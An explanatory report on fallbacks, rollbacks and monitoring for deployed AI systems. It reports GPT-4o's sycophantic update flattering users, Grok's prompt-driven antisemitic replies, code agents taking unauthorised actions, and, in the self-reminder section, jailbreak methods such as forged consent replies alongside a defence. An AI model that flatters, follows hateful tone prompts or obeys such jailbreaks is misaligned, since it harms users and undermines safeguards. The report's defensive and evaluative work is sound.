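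Zhang and colleagues compared these two rules using 42 faulty programs and two editors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a total of 84 cases. In each case, they applied both rules to the same faulty program, two proposals and test results. At least one proposal passed in 70 cases, so the rules led to the same choice. In the other 14, the first rule always left an unsafe program running, and the second never did.

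The direction of this result follows from the design, because the current program had failed its tests and the original was known to be correct. The new information is that both proposals failed in one case out of six, even with two strong editors.

### What more testing can and cannot fix

In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues used 432 candidate pools from earlier runs, each containing the current version and the two proposals from one round. They kept the pools, costs and test results fixed and calculated how the choice of program would change if the system used only some of its 24 tests.

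If a faulty version fails f of the 24 tests, the probability that it passes a random selection of K tests is

P = C(24 − f, K) / C(24, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K tests out of n. For example, a version that fails three tests has a 40% chance of passing a random six, an 11% chance of passing a random 12, and no chance of passing all 24.

More testing therefore makes the system less likely to accept a faulty version. But with all 24 tests, 25 of the 432 pools had no version that passed. Keeping the current version meant running an unsafe program in 14 of those 25 pools and a program with some other fault in the other 11. Restoring the original gave a correct program in all 432 pools.

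The existing tests had already found the faults, but the system had no safe instruction for what to do next, so more tests could not have closed this gap. The 14 unsafe pools came from only three runs, all with Qwen3 Coder as the editor, so they are better evidence of how the problem works than of how common it is.

The same thing happened in a longer experiment with 198 runs, in which the system always kept the current version when nothing passed. After the system began using all 24 tests, it selected an unsafe program 346 times. Each time, it had just rejected that program and both proposals, then ran the program again. Qwen3 Coder accounted for all but one of these cases.

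Better editors shorten the period of unsafe operation but do not remove it. Zhang and colleagues ran six more rounds from each of the 42 faulty programs, giving 252 choices of program for each row and rule below. The first row combines the three editors that had produced the faults.

| Editor | Correct choices when keeping the current version | Correct choices when restoring the original |
|---|---|---|
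| Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder | 140 | 252 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 245 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 239 | 252 |

Changing which program the editor revised also helped. When the first three editors worked from the original code rather than the faulty code, they made 212 correct choices instead of 140, even though the system still kept the current version when nothing passed. One of the 42 programs was unsafe at the end, compared with 14. The system can therefore choose separately which program to run now and which to repair.

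### A saved version can go out of date

Restoring the original worked because it was still correct. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the rules change by making some permissions depend on an earlier grant that someone could revoke. The original program remained correct in all 72 runs because it checked the current permission before every action. But the most recent version that passed all the old tests was unsafe in 20 runs and faulty in some other way in 15. A developer who had saved that version as a fallback could not have seen the problem in its test record.

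In another experiment, a new requirement for receipts made every earlier version wrong, including the original. The only safe fallback was to pause until the editor produced a version that passed, which took one round in 23 of the 24 runs and two in the other.

A safer rule is to restore an earlier version only if it passes the current tests, and to pause if none does. In all 288 runs of the main experiment, this rule ended with a correct program. The final programs cost 43.5% less to run than the originals on average, not counting the cost of testing. The ordinary procedure had no such fallback and used the full set of tests only from the fourth round. It saved 60.9%, but only 193 of its 288 final programs were correct.

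Zhang and colleagues also tried a guardrail that blocked unauthorised actions as they happened. None of the 288 final programs was unsafe, but only 253 were fully correct, because some failed to complete work that the user had permitted. As with the transfers in SEVerA, blocking forbidden actions did not ensure that the agent completed its task.

### Four ways to continue after a failed step

An application that produces an answer in steps has more options than keeping or replacing the whole answer. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them on maths problems. A small language model writes a solution one step at a time, and a second model, the verifier, gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The system accepts a step if its score is high enough and otherwise has the small model write another.

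In one example, the model had to add 6/3, 5/3 and 1, and gave 12/3. The verifier scored this step 0.11. The second attempt repeated the mistake and scored 0.06. The third gave the correct answer, 14/3, and scored 0.95, above the example's threshold of 0.5.

The comparison of fallbacks used a much stricter threshold of 0.99 and allowed 32 attempts at each step. If each attempt passes with probability p, the probability that all 32 fail is (1 − p)³², which is about 3% when p is 10% and 52% when p is 2%. The fallback therefore runs mostly on steps that the model rarely gets right.

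| Response when all 32 attempts fail | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and answer "I don't know" | Lower than going back one step | Fewer than going back one step |
| Continue from the rejected attempt with the highest score | Lower than going back one step | Fewer than going back one step |
| Go back one step: delete the previous step and write it again | Highest | More than stopping or using a rejected attempt |
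| Restart: delete the whole solution and begin again | Lower than going back one step | Most |

Going back one step gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. One likely reason is that the verifier sometimes accepts a step that can't lead to a solution, which becomes apparent only when the model tries to continue. Deleting the last step can fix this while keeping the earlier work. A restart also deletes the good steps, so the model has to generate them again. Continuing from a rejected attempt builds the rest of the solution on a step that the verifier marked as wrong.

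The system could go back or restart indefinitely, so it needs a limit. Uscidda and colleagues allowed eight of these actions by default and varied the number in this comparison.

The ranking depends on how the experiment scores answers. Its scoring treats "I don't know" as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, stopping gives 40 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 50 responses of "I don't know", while going back gives 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones. Going back is more accurate, but if each wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, stopping scores 30 (40 − 10) and going back scores 10 (55 − 45).

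The compute figures are also incomplete, because they count only the tokens that the small model generates. They leave out the verifier, which ran about 20 times per problem at the strict threshold. The main verifier has 7 billion parameters, while the models writing the solutions have 1 or 3 billion, so running it could take substantial compute.

### From these tasks to a public application

The comparison with identical proposals gives the clearest evidence about a fallback, because the two systems differ only in the fallback. But it covers only the next choice. After one round the systems run different programs, so the editor may propose different repairs.

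A company could run a similar comparison by saving conversations in which its main model failed and testing several fallbacks on them. The test would have the same limit, because it would show each fallback's next response but not how the customer would have replied.

These experiments also had resources that public applications often lack. The maths problems had known answers, and the permission tasks began with a correct program and precise rules. Even so, in one experiment with 48 runs, every final program passed the main tests, but three of them took unauthorised actions when familiar events occurred in new combinations.

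The customer-service results are closer to a real product, but the customers are simulated. The benchmark scores what the agent resolves, so it generally counts a transfer as a failure even if a person would have solved the problem. It therefore doesn't measure whether the transfer was a good fallback, which would depend on how long the customer waited and whether the person could help.

Zhang and colleagues also tried their methods on simulated airline and retail conversations, where the editor changed the agent's notes and its selection of earlier messages. With the rule that restores an earlier version only after retesting it, the agent completed 176 of 320 tasks at the start and 167 of 320 after six rounds, a difference small enough to be chance. It also used 4.3% more tokens, so the large savings from the permission tasks did not carry over.

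## Emergency prompt changes and rollback: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

A company can change how its public chatbot behaves for every user by editing the system prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the effects of a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, until it could restore the previous version. In July 2025, instructions added to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, led to replies that praised Adolf Hitler.

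### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

The April update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or inclined to please users even when that did not help them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave these details in a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), and a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

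OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score well on several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes to memory and newer training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

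The combined update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | Mostly about malicious users, with no test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

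The user trial was unlikely to reveal this fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up clicks. Only the expert testers noticed anything, and they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

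### The prompt as a stopgap

OpenAI gives dates but few times of day. The hours below are calculated using noon where the time is unknown, so they could be wrong by half a day.

| Hours since the rollout began | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| 24 | Friday | The release is complete |
| 72 | Sunday | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable |
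| 83 | Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| 96 | Monday | OpenAI begins to restore the previous model |
| 120 | Tuesday | The previous model is back for everyone |

The new prompt was the only protection for about half a day, and it covered a shrinking share of users for another day while OpenAI restored the older model. Users had the faulty model for about three days before OpenAI decided to act, so faster detection would have saved more time than a faster fix.

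A prompt is quicker to change than a model because it is a short text that the application sends with each request. Once OpenAI edits it, new requests include the new version. A model is a very large file of numbers that engineers have to load onto many machines while those machines continue to serve users. OpenAI already had the previous version of GPT-4o, but took around 24 hours to restore it in order to keep the service stable. Training a corrected model would have taken even longer. Because prompts are quick to change, they are also useful for giving a model recent news. Willison (2026) quotes a system prompt that gives Claude information about events after its training data ends.

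OpenAI did not publish either version of the ChatGPT prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares copies that a user extracted from the chatbot. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be honest and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

The fault was in the model, although this comparison seemed to trace it to the prompt and an OpenAI employee had already written that the original system message had unintended effects. OpenAI later said that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. A change of prompt can therefore improve behaviour without showing what caused the problem.

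Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that instructing a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy when it would be obvious. OpenAI's accounts do not show whether this happened. OpenAI wrote that it changed the prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact", but gave no figure for the effect. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have needed to send the same messages to the updated model with the old and new prompts and count the sycophantic answers.

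### What xAI added to Grok's prompt

Grok replies when someone mentions its account in a post on X, after reading the surrounding thread. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of xAI's explanation, and a Dutch site, *Groks instructies*, reproduces all of it.

According to xAI, a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally attached a set of retired instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change. They then removed instructions and compared the results to find the ones responsible. xAI blamed three of them, which told Grok:

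- to speak bluntly and not fear offending "people who are politically correct"
- to reflect the tone, context and language of the post
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

A model that follows an instruction to match the tone of a thread full of hate speech will produce more of it. xAI found that these lines made Grok favour agreeing with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing. ChatGPT's old prompt also told the model to match the user's tone, but OpenAI ruled out that line as the cause of ChatGPT's fault. Such an instruction may do little harm in a private chat but a great deal in a public thread that strangers can fill with abuse.

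xAI's other services ran on the same model without the added text, and xAI reported that they were unaffected. That is good evidence that the prompt was at fault. xAI deleted the added instructions, replayed the posts and threads that had led to bad replies, and added monitoring and checks before release. It did not publish how often Grok gave offensive replies with each line present or absent, so nobody outside the company can say how much any one deletion helped.

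OpenAI changed the prompt to quickly counteract a fault in the model, then restored the older model as a lasting fix. xAI's fault was in the prompt itself, so the company fixed it by deleting text. If xAI had instead added a rule against hate speech, the prompt would have contained two conflicting instructions.

### What the published prompts leave out

xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share and track changes to files. That record contains a different suspect. WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that on 6 July xAI added a line telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them. xAI removed the line on the night of 8 July, after switching the bot off.

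xAI blamed the line about offending people, but that line never appeared in the public record of Grok's prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Willison (2025) pointed this out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

Grok's prompt changed twice within about two days, once in public and once by accident, so their effects can't be separated by timing alone. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the offensive replies to the published line. But it also reports that xAI brought back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers on 15 July, which suggests xAI did not consider that line the main cause.

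By mid-July, the new Grok 4 model could answer "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier replies. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt again, adding a line that required independent analysis (Willison, 2025).

### Measuring the prompt from outside

A New York Times test came closer to isolating the effect of a prompt. According to The Decoder, reporters used Grok's API to ask the same 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago.

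One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose under its 16 May prompt, but under its 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, many on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

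A few sentences in the prompt could therefore shift answers on many subjects, though not always in the intended direction. A business version of Grok that lacked xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The test measured political leaning, not hate speech. It also relied on known prompts, so it could not reproduce the retired instructions that xAI had attached by accident.

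### Versions, review and rollback

Grok's July failure was its third prompt incident of the year. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder told users in posts reported by Fortune (2025) that an employee had added it without asking anyone. The company removed the instruction. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI reversed what it called an "unauthorized modification".

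xAI did have a review process for prompt changes in May, but someone had bypassed it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's promises to publish its prompts, prevent changes without review and have people monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, the retired instructions went live. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had actually introduced.

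Each incident calls for a somewhat different control:

| Incident | What failed | A control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February | An employee changed the prompt alone | Approval from a second person |
| Grok, May | Someone bypassed the review | Software that refuses to load an unapproved prompt |
| Grok, July | Code attached retired instructions | A check on the complete prompt just before the model receives it |
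| GPT-4o, April | No launch test measured sycophancy | A test for it, and a release in stages |

The July case shows why saving versions of a prompt file is not enough. Applications often assemble a prompt from several pieces, such as general rules, a description of tools and details about the user. The combined text can be wrong even when every piece has an approved version. A developer can guard against this by recording the fixed parts of the assembled prompt with each reply and sending an alert if they differ from the approved text.

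Using the retired instructions was also an accidental rollback, since they came from an earlier period of Grok's development but the code could still load them. A saved prompt, like the saved programs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, needs to pass the current tests before anyone restores it.

Developers also need to roll back prompts and models together. A prompt written to suppress flattery in one version of GPT-4o might make a less flattering version curt. Developers who record which prompt ran with which model can restore a combination that has already worked.

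Tests have to be large enough to find rare faults. Suppose a new prompt makes one reply in 1,000 offensive. A test with 500 typical posts has a 61% chance of missing the fault (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and one with 3,000 posts still has a 5% chance. The posts also have to include hostile threads, because the fault might never appear in polite ones. In its statement, xAI wrote that it normally tests Grok's prompt and tools against many kinds of X user before release, but it did not say whether the code change of 7 July went through those tests.

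MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, a practitioner's article about the May incident, recommends giving each new prompt to a small share of users first. This limits the damage from faults that tests miss, but it delays urgent corrections. A sensible compromise is to restore a previously tested prompt for everyone at once, but release newly written text in stages even during an emergency.

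Publishing system prompts lets outsiders review them, but only if the published text matches the text in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps and xAI published those for Grok, but it found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in their report on each model. Anthropic's public archive goes back to July 2024, and Willison (2026) has converted it into a version history that readers can browse change by change.

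### The self-reminder experiment of 2023

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) had already measured whether a short corrective prompt could make a model safer against jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Many jailbreaks tell the model to play a character with no rules. The defence placed one reminder before the user's message and another after it, both telling ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content.

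The researchers combined 58 jailbreak texts with 10 harmful requests, such as writing a blackmail letter, to make 580 test messages. They sent each message to four models five times, with and without the reminder.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the reminder | With the reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 77% |
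| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% | 20% |

The reminder helped least with Vicuna, whose developers had not emphasised safety in its training. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works by bringing out values the model has already learned. If so, a corrective prompt would also have limited effect on a model whose latest training has taught it the wrong behaviour.

ChatGPT's starting figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only jailbreaks that worked on it more than 20% of the time. The reminder still stopped most of them. Placing the reminder both before and after the message worked better than using either position alone. The reminder also generally remained effective against two attacks that told ChatGPT to ignore the surrounding instructions.

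The reminder was much less effective against an attack that included a forged reply from ChatGPT, apparently because text that looks like the model's own earlier consent can outweigh a reminder. In a separate test, the researchers tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses. For addresses from a common domain, the reminder cut the success rate of an ordinary jailbreak from 62.6% to 21.0%. When the attacker also inserted a fake reply in which ChatGPT agreed to the new rules, the rate fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

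The researchers also tested whether the reminder harmed ordinary use. Scores on most of 12 standard language tasks changed by less than two percentage points. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0% accuracy, was in a task where the model decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers attribute this drop to more cautious "neutral" answers. The reminder also made ChatGPT talk more about its own responsibility.

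That result shows a drawback of caution, but it doesn't measure needless refusals, because models rarely refuse tasks such as translation and summarising. A better test would compare refusals with and without the corrective prompt on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process.

### How well newer models follow the system prompt

The models in that experiment are now old. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) tested 32 configurations of newer models on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. For instance, the prompt bans the word "example", and the user either asks the model to say it or asks for "a couple of examples". In others, the conflicting instruction is hidden in text that a tool returns, such as an email.

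Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% for the worst configuration to 97.8% for the best. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, and the user's instructions in 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool. The system rules hardest to enforce against users were those about which tools the model may call, which is a problem for developers because an unauthorized tool call can do more damage than prohibited wording.

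McCauley and colleagues also varied how forcefully they worded the rules. One stricter system prompt instructed the model to ignore attempts to override it, and another specified the refusal it should give. Stronger wording improved compliance for only some models, so developers who add "never" and "under no circumstances" to a failing prompt should test the result on the model they use.

In some models, the system prompt has less authority than the user's message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of opposing instructions, for example about which language to answer in. It put one instruction in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then compared the results with a version that had both in the user's message. A positive score in this comparison means that the model gave extra weight to the system prompt.

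Three models scored above zero, with Gemma-4-31B highest at +0.45. Three scored below zero, meaning they followed the system prompt less often than the comparison predicted. These included two Llama models, at −0.26 and −0.29. When the user's message imitated a jailbreak, the Llama models almost never followed the system prompt. An emergency edit to the system prompt may be a poor way to control models like these, and the application needs a check outside the model.

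Even a good set of test cases can produce the wrong result if another model grades the answers. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that AI judges often preferred answers that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On a subset of examples where such conflicts were frequent, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A company that relied on such a judge could approve a prompt because users can override it.

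These conflicts differ from OpenAI's problem in April 2025. ChatGPT's users were mostly not asking for flattery, so the corrective prompt had to counteract a tendency from training rather than a user request. A model could therefore score well on such benchmarks and still flatter people.

The tests by McCauley and colleagues also give the model only one message from the user. In a long conversation, tens of thousands of words may separate the system prompt from the latest message, including earlier answers that already show the unwanted behaviour. By the time OpenAI changed its prompt, late on a Sunday night, many users would have had conversations full of flattering replies. A test of an emergency prompt should include conversations that already contain the faulty answers.

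## Silent quality loss and sudden withdrawal: two Claude episodes

In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers began to make some of Claude's answers worse. Applications built on Claude received no error, and the company took about a month to find the causes. In June 2026, a government order made Anthropic switch off its two newest models within hours, and every request to those models failed.

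### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and sells it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three separate faults overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4–16 September, later on Amazon's cloud |
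| Wrong settings on servers with Google's TPU chips | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of words | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version of the model that could read a million tokens at once. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none.

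About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one misrouted message. Even a low misrouting rate can affect many people over time. If 0.8% of conversations go to the wrong server, someone who starts 45 conversations has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

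The third fault had a longer history. To choose each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. The TPU chips did some of this arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and some with 32-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

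### Why no error appeared

These faults changed the words Claude wrote but did not stop it from answering, so checks for timeouts, error codes or empty replies would not have revealed them. A search for Thai or Chinese characters in English answers would have caught part of the second fault, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process. Retrying might not have helped with the first fault, because sticky routing could send the retry to the same server.

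Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and completes the test task. The scores were also too noisy to show a small drop in quality. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Users had complained since early August, but at first these complaints looked like normal variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase to the change in traffic routing.

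An early notice, which Willison quotes, described a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1's quality that ended on 28 August. By then the routing fault had been active for about three weeks.

Developers could have avoided most of the damage by using the same models through another company's cloud. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults did not affect either platform. Switching clouds keeps the same model and prompt, so it is one of the least disruptive fallbacks, but developers first have to notice that something is wrong.

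### Similar losses since then

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it released code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
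- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

None of these changes affected Anthropic's API. A developer who monitored only the model would have seen nothing unusual, because the faults were in the application around it.

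One user, Stella Laurenzo, found the decline by analysing 6,852 session files from her own use of Claude Code. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's staff had been less likely to notice the decline, partly because many of them used different builds from the public one.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy fell when the system repeatedly summarised a long conversation. A bug in under 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. In May 2026, the head of Codex acknowledged two more bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 for 48 hours, according to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

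Official notices may come late or be vague. In *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, OpenAI at first wrote only that it was investigating a potential issue. Developers could not tell from this whether the answers were worse or merely slow.

### Detecting a change from outside

A developer can send the same test prompts on a schedule and compare the answers with earlier ones. Because a model's output is partly random, the answers differ even when nothing has changed, so the comparison has to be statistical.

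Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that works as follows:

1. It sends a fixed set of prompts several times each, 800 short requests in total, and converts every answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar answers have similar embeddings.
2. It repeats this every few hours.
3. For each prompt, it calculates the "energy distance" between the old answers X and the new answers Y, and adds up the results.
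4. It mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a total at least as large. If this rarely happens, the model has probably changed.
5. It combines the evidence from successive checks. When the evidence passes a threshold, it reports a change and takes the latest answers as the new baseline.

The energy distance is

E = 2·avg‖X − Y‖ − avg‖X − X′‖ − avg‖Y − Y′‖

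where X′ and Y′ are other answers from the same sets. If the model is unchanged, old and new answers differ from each other about as much as answers within each set do, and E is close to zero.

Leshin and colleagues tested this on a model they hosted themselves, with hourly checks. The monitor needed one check to detect a different model family, a new version, different serving software or lower numerical precision, and 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. In December 2025 the monitor also reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a failure.

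Sending 800 requests every few hours costs money. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. With randomness at its minimum, an ordinary prompt always produces the same first token, while a border input sometimes produces one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, and one of the two tokens then stops appearing.

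The method finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. For most commercial APIs, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring then cost about a thirtieth as much as with the next best method that uses only the model's output. The tests covered 131 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model).

Some providers also return the probability of each token, which contains much more information than the token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these probabilities to detect changes as small as one additional training step. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

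### Measuring whether answers got worse

All three methods detect a change, which could be an improvement. To measure a loss, a developer needs questions with known answers and should compare the results question by question.

Suppose a model answered 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly last month and 770 today. If the two tests used different questions, a drop this large would happen by chance about once in 20 comparisons. But suppose both tests used the same questions, and 40 answers went from right to wrong while 10 went from wrong to right. If the model had not changed, each of those 50 answers would be equally likely to have moved in either direction, and the probability that at least 40 went from right to wrong would be about 1 in 84,000.

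This calculation is called McNemar's test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) used it to look for the small quality losses that can occur when engineers make a model cheaper to run. It found one in Llama 3.1 8B, with about a 1 in 59,000 probability that the result was chance.

Faults that affect few requests remain hard to detect. In the controlled tests by Leshin and colleagues, every request reached the altered model. The routing fault of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests, so only about six of 800 test requests would have gone to the wrong servers. At that rate, a set of 50 questions would have had a 67% chance of missing those servers. At the 16% peak, about eight of the 50 would have reached them. Scheduled tests might have revealed the worst hours but probably not the first three weeks.

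The prompts also have to resemble real use. A test that always starts a new session could not have found the Claude Code bug that affected idle sessions. At least some tests should run through the complete application and include long conversations resumed after a break.

User reports can cover these gaps if developers can connect them to a cause. During its Codex investigation, OpenAI linked each report to the hardware that had produced the answer, and its engineers sorted through more than 100 reports a day. A smaller company could record the model, host and prompt version with each thumbs-down click and compare the thumbs-down rates. A jump for one host or version would show developers where to look for the cause.

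### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

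The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that a notice appeared on Anthropic's status page about three and a half hours after the order arrived.

Switching hosts did not help this time. Amazon's cloud service revoked access in every region, according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its coding assistant. Older Claude models remained available on both services, so applications had to switch models.

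The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the large cloud platforms afterwards. Applications had been without it for almost 19 days, and for most of that time they had no return date to plan around.

A withdrawal can be much more orderly. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced on 28 August that the company would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding application. It proposed a final date of 12 November, which gave 76 days to test replacements.

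### Failover step by step

Failover usually consists of five steps:

1. Timeout. The application stops waiting for an answer after a fixed period, for example 30 seconds.
2. Limited retries. It tries again once or twice, with growing pauses, if the error is likely to clear.
3. Circuit breaker. After repeated failures, it stops calling the service for a while. Engineers say that the breaker is "open".
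4. Backup. While the breaker is open, requests go straight to another model.
5. Return. After a cooling-off period, the application sends a trial request. If it succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the application waits again.

Without a circuit breaker, a 30-second timeout and two retries make each user wait at least 90 seconds before the backup starts. Once the breaker opens, later users get the backup immediately.

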